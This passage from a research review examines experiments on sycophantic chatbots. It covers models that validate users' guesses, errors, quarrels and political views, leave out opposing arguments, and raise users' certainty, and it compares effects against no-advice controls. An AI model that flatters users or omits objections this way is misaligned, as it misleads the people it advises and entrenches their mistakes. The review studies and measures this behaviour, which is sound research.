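Memory profiles had the largest effect on three of the models, but they came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than what the model knows about the user. Consistent with this, unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though they contained nothing about the student.

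The sizes of these changes are uncertain. They come from a regression with separate terms for men and for liberals, so its main estimate, as written, describes the participants who were neither, and there were only eight of them. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or politics, but 38 people are too few to rule them out. The researchers also built the memory profiles themselves, and commercial systems may work differently.

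This test is more relevant to omission than most because it grades replies on whether they raise one particular objection, that the user was partly at fault. The share of non-sycophantic replies is therefore the rate at which the model raises that objection. For Gemini, the rate falls from 70% to about 25% when the model has a memory profile. Both figures are high estimates, because even a faint hint of fault counts as raising the objection.

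The students also rated short explanations of policies on ten political topics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini wrote these with or without the students' conversations as context. Context alone did not bring the explanations closer to the students' views, but they were closer when the model had inferred a student's politics more accurately. On a four-point scale, explanations from models with a very accurate understanding were roughly a quarter to half a point closer than those from models with none. The prompts contained no opinion, so a test that measures only responses to stated opinions ("I think...") would miss this kind of sycophancy.

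### Objections that never appear

Most benchmarks reduce each reply to a verdict. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), for example, scores replies to 4,950 opinion prompts by matching keywords: 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement. Suppose the man with chest pain says he has reflux, and two models each reply that he may be right but should keep an open mind. One adds that pain on exertion, quick relief with rest, no help from antacids and his smoking all suggest a heart problem. The other adds that many things can cause burning in the chest. Neither reply contains anything false, and both could score 0.5 because they partly agree, even though the first has a raise rate of 100% and the second has a raise rate of zero.

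A truthfulness score may reveal little about how sycophantic a reply is. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) graded 8,830 replies from Gemini models for both truthfulness and sycophancy. 94% received the highest truthfulness score, while the sycophancy scores varied more. A single language model assigned both scores, so this is weak evidence about how accurate the replies were.

Some tests look for missing content. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a benchmark of simulated mental health conversations in which models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. To attribute the shortfall to sycophancy, a tester would need to run the same conversations with a user who expresses no delusional belief. For ordinary advice, the tester would have to list the relevant objections beforehand and count how many the model mentions when the user states a view and when the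 user doesn't. A comparison of 54 models, described later, counts the arguments they raise instead of scoring only their verdicts.

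## Experiments with live models in which errors persisted

In five sets of experiments published in 2025 and 2026, people talked to live models, so each side could influence the other, unlike in studies with scripted users or fixed advice. All five link the model's agreement to people keeping or hardening their initial views. To tell whether the model caused this, we need to know how people would have done with a different adviser or none. We also need to know how they responded to the objections they received to tell whether confirmation bias contributed.

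### Guessing a number rule

Batista and Griffiths used a rule-guessing task to test their sampling account, in which a sycophantic adviser draws its examples from the user's guess. They told 557 people that 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule. The rule was "all three numbers are even", but participants had to work this out over three rounds with a chatbot running GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a triple, wrote their best guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the next two triples. Unlike Wason's participants, they could not propose their own triples.

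The chatbot's instructions differed between groups:

| Chatbot | How it chose triples | Found the rule | Mean change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | Triples that fit the rule but broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | Triples that fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
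| Default | No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth group had a chatbot that enthusiastically praised their thinking but had no instructions about triples, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

People who used ordinary GPT-5.1 grew slightly more confident and rarely found the rule, much like those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm every guess. The confirming chatbot gave only true examples, but it misled people by leaving out the even-number triples that would have disproved their guesses.

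The random chatbot, which gave impartial advice, led the default model by 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). The evidence that contradiction helps is weaker. The disconfirming group did not differ significantly from the confirming group (p = 0.143) and beat the default group only in a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

Contradiction may have helped less because it targeted one guess at a time. The researchers give 2-8-14 as a triple that breaks "increasing by 2". Someone who sees it can switch to "even numbers rising in equal steps", which is still wrong. A random triple such as 18-4-10 would rule out both guesses at once. So an adviser that simply opposes the user may be less useful than one that ignores the user's view.

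More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, than the confirming group, where 1.8% gave none. Those who stayed may have been more persistent, but this cannot explain the main result. Even if the same 16.1% had also given no final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the random group's rate of finding it would still be about 25%, four times the default group's.

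The experiment lacked two more important comparisons. No group worked without a chatbot, and some people would guess "even numbers" from 2-4-6 alone. The experiment therefore shows that the default model helped far less than random examples did, but not that it made anyone worse off. Also, no group used a GPT-5.1 that chose triples without seeing the guess. The model might continue 2-4-6 with 8-10-12 for everybody because the pattern is obvious, which would mislead people just as badly but would not be sycophancy.

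In the disconfirming group, people who found the rule lost more confidence than those who didn't, so a fall in confidence does not show that someone was still wrong. Those who failed to find the rule lost 15.8 points on average. The whole group lost an average of 20.6, so those who found it must have lost roughly 50. They had presumably replaced a guess they felt sure of with one they had only just thought of.

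### Wrong ideas that return as advice

In the number task, the researchers decided how agreeable each chatbot would be. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, instead gave everyone the same model, GPT-4o, and tracked users' own mistakes through the conversation. In each of four imagined survival scenarios, the 60 participants, who had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by usefulness, discussed the ranking with the model and submitted a final version. The researchers scored the top six items against an expert ranking, which GPT-4o did not have, and gave the highest places the most weight.

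People's first rankings contained 2.2 wrong items on average. For each additional wrong item, the model's recommended top six contained 0.26 more wrong items (95% interval 0.05 to 0.48), so people who began with better rankings tended to get better advice. People's final rankings were also worse when the model repeated a larger share of their errors. They were an estimated 0.09 worse, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it repeated all of the errors than when it repeated none.

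Some of this link may not come from the conversation. A compass looks useful even where it would not work, so it might mislead a person and a language model separately. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed GPT-4o's ranking from before it saw the person's. Koyuturk and colleagues also suggest that the model might reuse items because they are prominent in the text, without any tendency to please. Such reuse would still count as sycophancy under the definition used here.

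Between the second and third scenarios, all participants watched a video warning about sycophancy. Then 28 learned general tips for writing clear prompts, and the other 32 learned to leave their assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence. Compared with the general tips, the second training cut the odds that the model would put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had (odds ratio 0.26, interval 0.09 to 0.73). It did not significantly change how many of the user's wrong items the model repeated or how accurate the final rankings were, so measuring only exact copying would have made the training look successful.

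Everyone saw the warning video, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning helped. It also had no comparison group with a different adviser or no adviser. Users' first rankings predicted their final ones, but this could be because users stuck to their errors, the model repeated those errors to them, or both.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) directly varied how sycophantic the model was. They gave 24 undergraduates two machine-learning programs, one for predicting people's income and one for predicting wine quality, each with four planted errors. Students spent 10 to 15 minutes repairing each program, using a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other.

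Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions from another model that had seen the solutions. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the student's beliefs. The other had no extra instructions, but it tended to correct the misconceptions once it had the list.

The researchers measured how far each student closed the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one. On average, students closed 49% of the gap with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not distinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely within each condition, but the difference between conditions was significant (p = 0.003).

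The students included misconceptions in a similar share of their questions to both chatbots and relied on the answers about equally often, so the difference in results came mainly from the chatbots' answers. They spent 47.4% of their working time over-relying on the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the correcting one. This gap is partly due to how the researchers defined over-reliance. They counted it only when the chatbot had confirmed a misconception, so a chatbot that rarely confirms misconceptions can rarely produce it.

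Before and after each session, students also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (surely false) to 100 (surely true). The correcting chatbot raised their confidence-weighted accuracy, especially on statements they had been wrong about, while the sycophantic one did not. The estimated loss from sycophancy was 21.6 points for students who used chatbots less, but only about 4.4 for frequent users. The number of statements that students rated on the correct side of zero did not differ significantly between the chatbots.

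The size of these effects is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, because the correcting chatbot was unusually well informed, while an ordinary one has to work out for itself what the user has misunderstood. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their two chatbots may exaggerate the effect of sycophancy. They also encouraged students to state their own theories, because in pilot sessions the two chatbots had behaved alike when people asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code.

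### Quarrels and political opinions

Many of the questions people bring to chatbots, unlike program repairs, have no measurable result. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma that someone had posted to a Reddit forum, where readers had blamed the poster. They then read a prewritten reply that either excused or blamed them. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a live model for eight rounds.

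On seven-point scales, participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

| Experiment | Participants | In the right, after approval compared with disapproval | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, varied source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

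Neither a warm, humanlike tone nor telling participants that a person had written the reply changed these effects. In letters to the other person in the dilemma, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

Omission may explain part of the difference. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which is often the main disconfirming information in a quarrel.

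The approving model in the live chat was realistic, because it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, but the comparison model was not. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Neither model's verdict depended on what the user had done. The gap of 1.04 points combines the effects of automatic approval and automatic blame, and the experiment cannot separate them.

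The researchers left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. If a reply doesn't address who was at fault, users may conclude that they weren't, so not objecting can have the same effect as openly agreeing.

It is also unclear how many people in the live chat were in the wrong. Reddit readers had judged the imagined dilemmas, but nobody judged the real conflicts, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones. Someone who had behaved well and became surer of it after the chat did not make an error. The live experiment shows that the model's stance influenced how people judged themselves, but not that its approval made those judgments worse.

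Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared more groups in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans stated their position on gun control and how certain they were of it, both before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views, questioned another's, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment moved to abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used GPT-5.

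Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

These results show how much the choice of comparison matters. If Rathje and colleagues had included only the validating and challenging chatbots, as Cheng and colleagues did, they would have found a gap of about five points, and a reader might have attributed all of it to sycophancy when nearly half came from the challenge. The default model's result also differed from the number task, where ordinary GPT-5.1 performed like a chatbot told to confirm. The models and tasks differed, so a default model may well be harmless in one kind of conversation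 and misleading in another.

The shifts were small. No answer on gun control is correct in the way that "all even numbers" is, so a more extreme position is not necessarily less accurate. But a rise in certainty is hard to justify if the chatbot has presented only one side.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), tested which part of sycophancy moved attitudes. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated it or disagreed with it. Participants whose chatbot gave supporting facts ended up more extreme than those whose chatbot gave opposing facts. Without facts, validation and disagreement led to about the same extremity. Opinions apparently became entrenched mostly because the chatbot selected facts from one side, and praise and sympathy contributed little.

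### Whether the readers were biased

None of the five studies measured both how many objections the model raised and how many of those the reader took into account. Each does offer some information about the reader, though in two cases very little:

| Study | Sycophantic model compared with | Initial view recorded | Evidence about the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Impartial and contradicting chatbots | Yes | Confidence after contrary examples |
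| Koyuturk and colleagues | No other adviser | Yes | Errors kept in the final ranking |
| Bo and colleagues | Well-informed correcting chatbot | Yes | Helpful advice that students ignored |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Disapproving chatbot | No | Ratings after approval and disapproval |
| Rathje and colleagues | Default and challenging chatbots, chat about pets | Yes | Attitude shifts, choice of chatbot, ratings of bias |

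Only the study by Rathje and colleagues and the 30-task experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* had a group that answered the same questions without relevant advice.

Batista and Griffiths write that sycophantic AI compounds people's tendency to prefer confirming evidence. But their theory does not depend on that tendency, and their experiment gave it little chance to affect the results. Participants could not choose what to test, and a triple that contradicts a guess is hard to misread. Participants who saw such triples became much less confident, which is not how stubborn readers behave. The selection of examples could explain all the errors in the confirming group. People may give up a guess about a number rule more easily than a belief about their health or marriage, because they probably care less about it.

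Bo and colleagues describe one student who resisted a correction. The student thought the income model couldn't be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data) because it used only six features. Overfitting was one of the planted errors, and the correcting chatbot pointed it out directly. The student ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, and it is a clear example of a low uptake rate. But it is one case, and most students improved with the same chatbot. The researchers' category for ignored advice doesn't show how common such resistance was, because it also includes helpful suggestions that didn't contradict anything the student believed.

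The experiments on quarrels hint at a bias that the researchers do not discuss. The average rating in each group can be worked out from the published differences and percentages. After approval, people rated themselves between 5.1 and 5.3 on the seven-point scale in all three experiments. After disapproval, they rated themselves at about 3.3 and 3.6 in the two experiments with imaginary dilemmas, but at 4.2 when the dilemma was their own. People accepted approval equally in both settings, but they accepted blame less readily when it concerned something they had really done.

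Either confirmation bias or good judgment would produce that pattern. In the imagined dilemmas, other people had blamed the writer, while participants may not have been at fault in many of their own conflicts. They also knew far more about those conflicts than they had told the chatbot. Without a rating from before the conversation, nobody can tell how much either model changed their views.

Rathje and colleagues did record attitudes beforehand. On average, readers moved 2.68 points towards the extreme after validation and 2.28 points away from it after a challenge, shifts that seem similar in size. Readers who dismissed objections should have moved much less after the challenge, so these readers did not simply ignore a chatbot that disagreed with them. The averages could still hide some resistance, because someone already at the end of the scale can become more moderate but not more extreme.

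Participants were more one-sided when they judged and chose the chatbots. They saw the validating ones as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. Given a choice, they also preferred to talk to the validating ones. This is biased search in the choice of adviser rather than the choice of question. It may matter more in daily life than in an experiment, because researchers can assign someone a challenging chatbot, while a user at home can close it and open another.

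### Trust and preference

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones. In the live chat, they reported 8% more trust in the approving model's competence, 9% more trust in its integrity and a 13% higher likelihood of using it again for similar questions. Some described the approving model as fair or objective. People who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more than people who believed it came from an AI, but the reply influenced both groups' judgments equally.

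These ratings may reflect dislike of unfair blame as much as a taste for flattery, since the alternative was a model that condemned whatever the participants had done. The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment had a more reasonable alternative, a chatbot that corrected them. They rated it and the sycophantic chatbot about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and gave the correcting one higher marks for suggesting alternatives, improving the program and keeping them engaged. With only 24 students, the experiment could have missed a modest preference for either chatbot, but the result suggests that people don't necessarily dislike an adviser who corrects them.

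Equal ratings are still a poor warning signal when one chatbot leaves people with almost no improvement. Only 7 of the 24 students noticed a difference related to sycophancy, such as more agreement or fewer alternative ideas. Twelve noticed no difference, and five noticed only things like formatting or tone. Several blamed themselves. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had been less useful because their questions were uninformed, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they had not asked for any. Many students could describe chatbots agreeing too readily in everyday use, but most failed to recognise it here, in a subject they were still learning.

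*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim et al., 2026) found that when people could choose among response styles, a majority picked the sycophantic one. They chose it because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

Rathje and colleagues' third experiment also suggests that a model might be able to keep the warmth people like while restoring the facts that a sycophantic answer leaves out, because validation accounted for people's enjoyment and one-sided facts accounted for their more extreme attitudes. No group received both validation and facts from both sides, so the experiment did not test whether people would still enjoy such a chatbot or consider it unbiased.

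## An experiment in which agreeing advice moderated decisions

A sycophantic chatbot can be worse than an impartial one and still be better than no chatbot. Most of the live experiments above could not detect this, because they had no group that decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Their default chatbot favoured whatever people were already inclined to do, yet it made people's decisions less extreme, which surprised most of the researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed.

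### Thirty decisions

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of thirty. The tasks came from earlier research, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not choose ones that suited a particular result. Seven had a correct answer, such as the amount of a tax bill. The rest, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how to split $1,000 between savings and shares, depended partly on the participant's values, tastes or guesses about other people. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the decision could affect a real payment.

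After reading a task, participants pressed one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning. In the giving task, the buttons read "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". The researchers call the lower option "down" and the higher one "up". For each task, they then randomly assigned participants to decide straight away, talk to a default chatbot first, or talk to a more sycophantic one first.

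Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions to be friendly and keep replies to about two sentences. The more sycophantic one was also told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each chat began with a ready-made message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning. Participants edited this message in only 14% of chats.

### How many arguments got through

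The researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the options. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read every conversation and marked which of these arguments the chatbot had raised, so the measure also shows which ones it left out.

Conlon and Schwardmann report that the default chatbot was 28.7 percentage points likelier to raise an argument when it supported the user's leaning. That figure is easy to misread, because it is an interaction term in a regression. The regression starts from 39.1%, the rate at which the chatbot raised "down" arguments with people leaning down. It subtracts 12.2 points if the argument favours "up" and 14.6 points if the person leans up, and adds 28.7 points if both are true. Adding the terms gives the raise rate for each combination:

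| Chatbot | User's leaning | Supporting arguments raised | Opposing arguments raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Up | 41.0% | 24.5% |
| Default | Down | 39.1% | 26.9% |
| More sycophantic | Up | 47.7% | 15.6% |
| More sycophantic | Down | 41.9% | 15.3% |

The default chatbot raised a given "up" argument with 41.0% of people leaning up and 26.9% of people leaning down, a gap of 14.1 points. For "down" arguments, the gap was 14.6 points. The 28.7-point figure is the sum of these two gaps, so a person's leaning changed the chance of hearing a given argument by about 14 points. This is still clear evidence of sycophancy, because each gap compares how often the chatbot raised the same argument with users with different leanings. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gaps were 32.4 and 26.3 points.

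The extra instruction worked mostly by leaving out opposing arguments. It cut their rate by 9 to 12 points and raised the rate for supporting arguments by 3 to 7.

The measured rates for opposing arguments may be too high because the grading was imperfect. Claude agreed with human raters on 79% of the arguments, and the human raters agreed with one another on 73%. The researchers note that these figures are consistent with Claude being right 93% of the time. If it made both kinds of error equally often, false positives would inflate the low rates most, and the true rates for opposing arguments with people leaning up would be about 20% for the default chatbot and 10% for the more sycophantic one.

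### Decisions moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation as the difference between the average final decisions of people who had leaned up and people who had leaned down. They expressed it in standard deviations of the decisions that people made without a chat.

| Condition | Change among people leaning up | Change among people leaning down | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
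| No chat | – | – | 1.03 |
| Default chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

The default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic one had no significant effect compared with no chat. The two chatbots' effects differed significantly (p < 0.001), so sycophancy did push people towards their leanings, but with the default chatbot something else outweighed that push.

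One participant's chat shows how this could happen. Each person in a group of three had $3 and could pay into a shared fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.2 and split equally. The participant leaned towards contributing little. The chatbot called that option tempting and explained that each dollar paid in would return only 40 cents to the person who paid it. But it pointed out that the group would gain if everyone contributed, and suggested a moderate amount. The participant gave $1.61.

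The size of the average effect depends partly on three tasks that allowed only two answers, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. Most people who lean towards cooperating go on to cooperate, so almost any change of mind, even a random one, counts as moderation. When the researchers replaced these choices with how sure people were of the "up" option, the estimated narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations (both figures adjust for differences between tasks and between people). The smaller figure is still clearly different from zero and is probably safer to quote.

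The estimates pointed towards moderation in 25 of the 30 tasks, and ten of those estimates were significant at the 10% level. Only one task, naming a price for coffee, showed significant polarisation at that level.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict what a sycophantic chatbot would do. Most of them (82.3%) predicted that it would push the two groups further apart. Only six predicted both of the experiment's findings, that a sycophantic chatbot moderated decisions and that sycophancy itself worked against moderation.

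### Accuracy and certainty

Moderation is an improvement only if people's first leanings were too strong or mistaken, so the tasks with correct answers matter most. After each decision, participants rated how certain they were that it was the best one for them. On tasks with answers on a scale, they also rated how sure they were that the right choice was on one side of a set point, such as above $1.50 in the giving task. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with no chat and adjusted for differences between tasks and people.

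| Measure | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Certainty, tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Gap in confidence between people leaning up and down | −0.05 | +0.12 |

The default chatbot made people more accurate. The more sycophantic one seems to have helped less, but the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.09, or 0.54 without the adjustments). The evidence is clearer for certainty, which the more sycophantic chatbot raised more than the default did on the tasks without a correct answer.

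People can become more certain because they learned something or because they were reassured, and the certainty ratings cannot distinguish the two. The chatbot that raised certainty most also left out most of the opposing arguments. This weakens Conlon and Schwardmann's conclusion that the default chatbot improved subjective decisions too, because they treat the rise in certainty as a sign that people found it informative.

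The last row of the table shows that the more sycophantic chatbot did not push decisions further apart, but it made people on each side significantly surer of their own direction. After such a chat, the man with chest pain might buy the same antacids but be slower to change his mind when they fail.

### Why a biased adviser might moderate

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people have usually thought of the arguments for their own leaning but overlooked some of the arguments against it, so an opposing argument is more likely to be new to them. For the man with chest pain, one mention of his heart could outweigh several remarks about reflux, because he has already thought of reflux.

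Suppose there are ten equally strong arguments on each side, and someone leaning up has already thought of eight supporting arguments and three opposing ones. These counts are invented, but the rates at which the chatbots raise arguments come from the experiment. The default chatbot would raise 4.1 supporting arguments, of which 0.8 would be new to her, and 2.5 opposing ones, of which 1.7 would be new. Most of the arguments she read would support her leaning, but most of the new ones would oppose it. With the more sycophantic chatbot, she would learn about as many supporting arguments (1.0) as opposing ones (1.1). The example assumes that the chatbot chooses arguments without regard to what she already knows.

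The more sycophantic chatbot raised about three supporting arguments for each opposing one, yet on average it left decisions where they would have been anyway. If only the arguments mattered, a rough estimate is that each opposing argument moved people about three times as far as each supporting one.

That result does not rule out confirmation bias, although it looks like the reverse. A biased reader might discount an unfamiliar objection by half and still be moved more by it than by a repeated familiar argument, though less than an unbiased reader would be. To measure the discount, the researchers would have needed to know which arguments each person had already considered and which ones they then took into account. They measured the raise rate in detail but not the uptake rate, so the experiment does not show how biased its readers were.

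The paper offers two further explanations. Mild flattery may make people more willing to listen to an objection, or people may discount the praise because they know that chatbots flatter. The evidence on discounting is mixed. People who used AI at least weekly moderated their decisions more than others did (0.26 against 0.10 standard deviations), as they might if they had learned from experience to read chatbots sceptically. But people who listed sycophancy among AI's drawbacks moderated no more than those who did not.

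Conlon and Schwardmann also test three rival explanations:

- **Backfire.** Obvious flattery might irritate people into reconsidering. More flattery should then moderate decisions more, and it moderated them less.
- **Noise.** A chat might simply make decisions more random, which would pull extreme answers towards the middle. But random answers would not be more accurate, and outside the two-answer tasks most decisions were far from the ends of the scale.
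- **Extra time.** People who chatted had about three more minutes to think. The researchers reject this explanation because the content of the chat affected the result, and because tasks with longer deliberation showed no more moderation.

The argument against extra time as the explanation is the weakest of the three. It rules out time as the only cause, but time could still account for part of the effect. If three minutes of thought moderated decisions by 0.2 standard deviations and strong sycophancy made them more extreme by the same amount, the more sycophantic chatbot would show no net effect, as it did. Thinking for longer could also have reduced errors. A group that spent three minutes writing down its own reasons, without a chatbot, would have separated the effect of time from the effect of the chatbot.

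The paper offers some evidence that information played a role. The share of supporting arguments in a chat predicted the chat's effect better than flattery or agreement did. People who had misunderstood the task at first, and so had more to learn, also moderated their decisions more, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

### When moderation is no improvement

Twenty-three of the thirty tasks had no correct answer, so moderation on those tasks could be good or bad. Someone who gives a lot because she values generosity gains nothing if a chatbot persuades her to give less. If two people lean in opposite directions because they want different things, moving their decisions closer together may make both worse off.

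Even when a question has a correct answer, a more moderate judgment can be less accurate. In one task, participants judged which of two bags a marble came from. The blue bag was twice as likely to be chosen as the red bag, but the marble was red, and red marbles made up 60% of the red bag and 40% of the blue one. The correct probability for the red bag is 43%, so advice helps if it moves a person from 25% to 40% but does harm if it moves them from 43% to 55%. The paper reports that the average error fell, but it does not separate people who first leaned the right way from those who leaned the wrong way, so it gives no correction rate or damage rate.

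The leanings may also have been easy to shift. Participants had met each problem only moments earlier and had little reason to defend their first reaction. The leanings were not arbitrary, since they predicted final decisions well when people did not chat. But the two buttons also showed participants the opposite option before the chat began, whereas the man with chest pain has no such prompt to consider his heart.

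The chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes, and the chatbot's replies averaged about 37 words. Each chat dealt with a new problem, so a belief could not grow from one chat to the next. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a much longer study, in which 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks or used no AI. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to consult AI and their inclination to consult friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The study didn't measure what people decided, so the effect of weeks of agreeable advice on decisions remains unknown.

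### Other models and users' preferences

The result would be less relevant to everyday use if the default chatbot were unusually frank. To check this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 raised more supporting arguments than opposing ones. About 65% were less sycophantic than the default chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the more sycophantic version. Sycophancy had shown no significant trend since 2024.

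The comparison covers only first replies, under the same instruction to be brief. About a quarter of the replies contained no argument for either side, and the researchers counted these as balanced. A bare ranking of antacids, for example, would count as balanced. Longer conversations might differ from first replies. In the experiment, the default chatbot raised 17% of opposing arguments in its first reply to people leaning up, compared with 24.5% over the whole chat.

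The effect also depended on the underlying model. With GPT-4o, the sycophantic instruction reduced moderation from 0.18 to 0.09 standard deviations. With the newer GPT-5.2, moderation was 0.24 standard deviations by default and disappeared under the sycophantic instruction. A newer model may therefore be both a better adviser by default and better at following an instruction to agree.

Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and the default was itself agreeable. The results suggest that people didn't want more sycophancy than they already had, but they may still prefer a sycophantic chatbot to one that challenges them.

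### Reconciling this result with the studies that found harm

A second experiment with a no-advice control also found little change in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked about 420 people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant.

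This null result does not rule out a sizeable drop in donations, since the published figures imply a 95% interval for the AI's effect from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. The average could also hide polarisation, if generous people gave more and reluctant people gave less. The researchers could not check this against the control group because they did not record that group's initial preferences. However, the AI did appear to accommodate participants. When asked directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70.

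The studies differ in what they compared, what they measured and what people were deciding:

| Study | Compared with | Main outcomes | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Decisions, errors, certainty | 30 mostly economic tasks |
| Maier and colleagues | No advice, human advice | Donation | Sharing a prize with a charity |
| Batista and Griffiths | Other chatbots | Finding a rule, confidence | Number puzzle |
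| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Blaming chatbot | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair | The user's own conflict |
| Rathje and colleagues, first experiment | Chat about pets, other chatbots | Extremity and certainty of attitudes | Gun control |

Differences in comparison groups explain much of the conflict between these studies. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their more sycophantic chatbot left decisions 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the less sycophantic one did, but about as polarised as in the group that did not chat. Without that group, they could have reported that sycophancy polarises. Batista and Griffiths had no group without relevant advice, and neither did Cheng and colleagues. Rathje and colleagues had one, and found that the default chatbot had no significant effect on how extreme people's attitudes were.

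The two studies agree on how sycophancy affects certainty. Rathje and colleagues found that a validating chatbot made people more certain of their political views, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that a more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their leanings.

The number puzzle probably gave a different result because its users saw less opposing evidence. In the decision tasks, about a quarter of the opposing arguments still reached the reader, and a single good one could change someone's mind. In the puzzle, the default chatbot seems to have supplied few triples that contradicted the user's guess. A sycophantic adviser may therefore do little harm while some objections still reach the reader, but much more harm once almost none do.

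Personal conflicts also differ from financial decisions because the chatbot has only one person's account of what happened. It can give the usual arguments for and against an investment, but if the user leaves out what the other person said in a quarrel, even an impartial chatbot may have no specific objection to offer. People also have more reason to defend their own behaviour than their first thoughts about a savings account. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or self-image is involved.

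The experiment's own moral tasks offer only weak evidence for this explanation. The default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations in moral tasks, which is not distinguishable from zero, and by 0.16 in the others. The difference between these effects could be due to chance (p = 0.30). Giving part of $3 to a stranger also threatens a person's self-image much less than admitting fault to a friend. An experiment that used real conflicts and included a group given no advice would test the explanation directly.

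## What users approve of and what records of real use show

In the experiments so far, researchers decided how agreeable each chatbot would be. Users have some influence on the chatbots they use every day, because developers train later versions to earn higher user ratings. If users rate agreement highly, their confirmation bias can help make those later versions more sycophantic.

### How ratings can teach a model to agree

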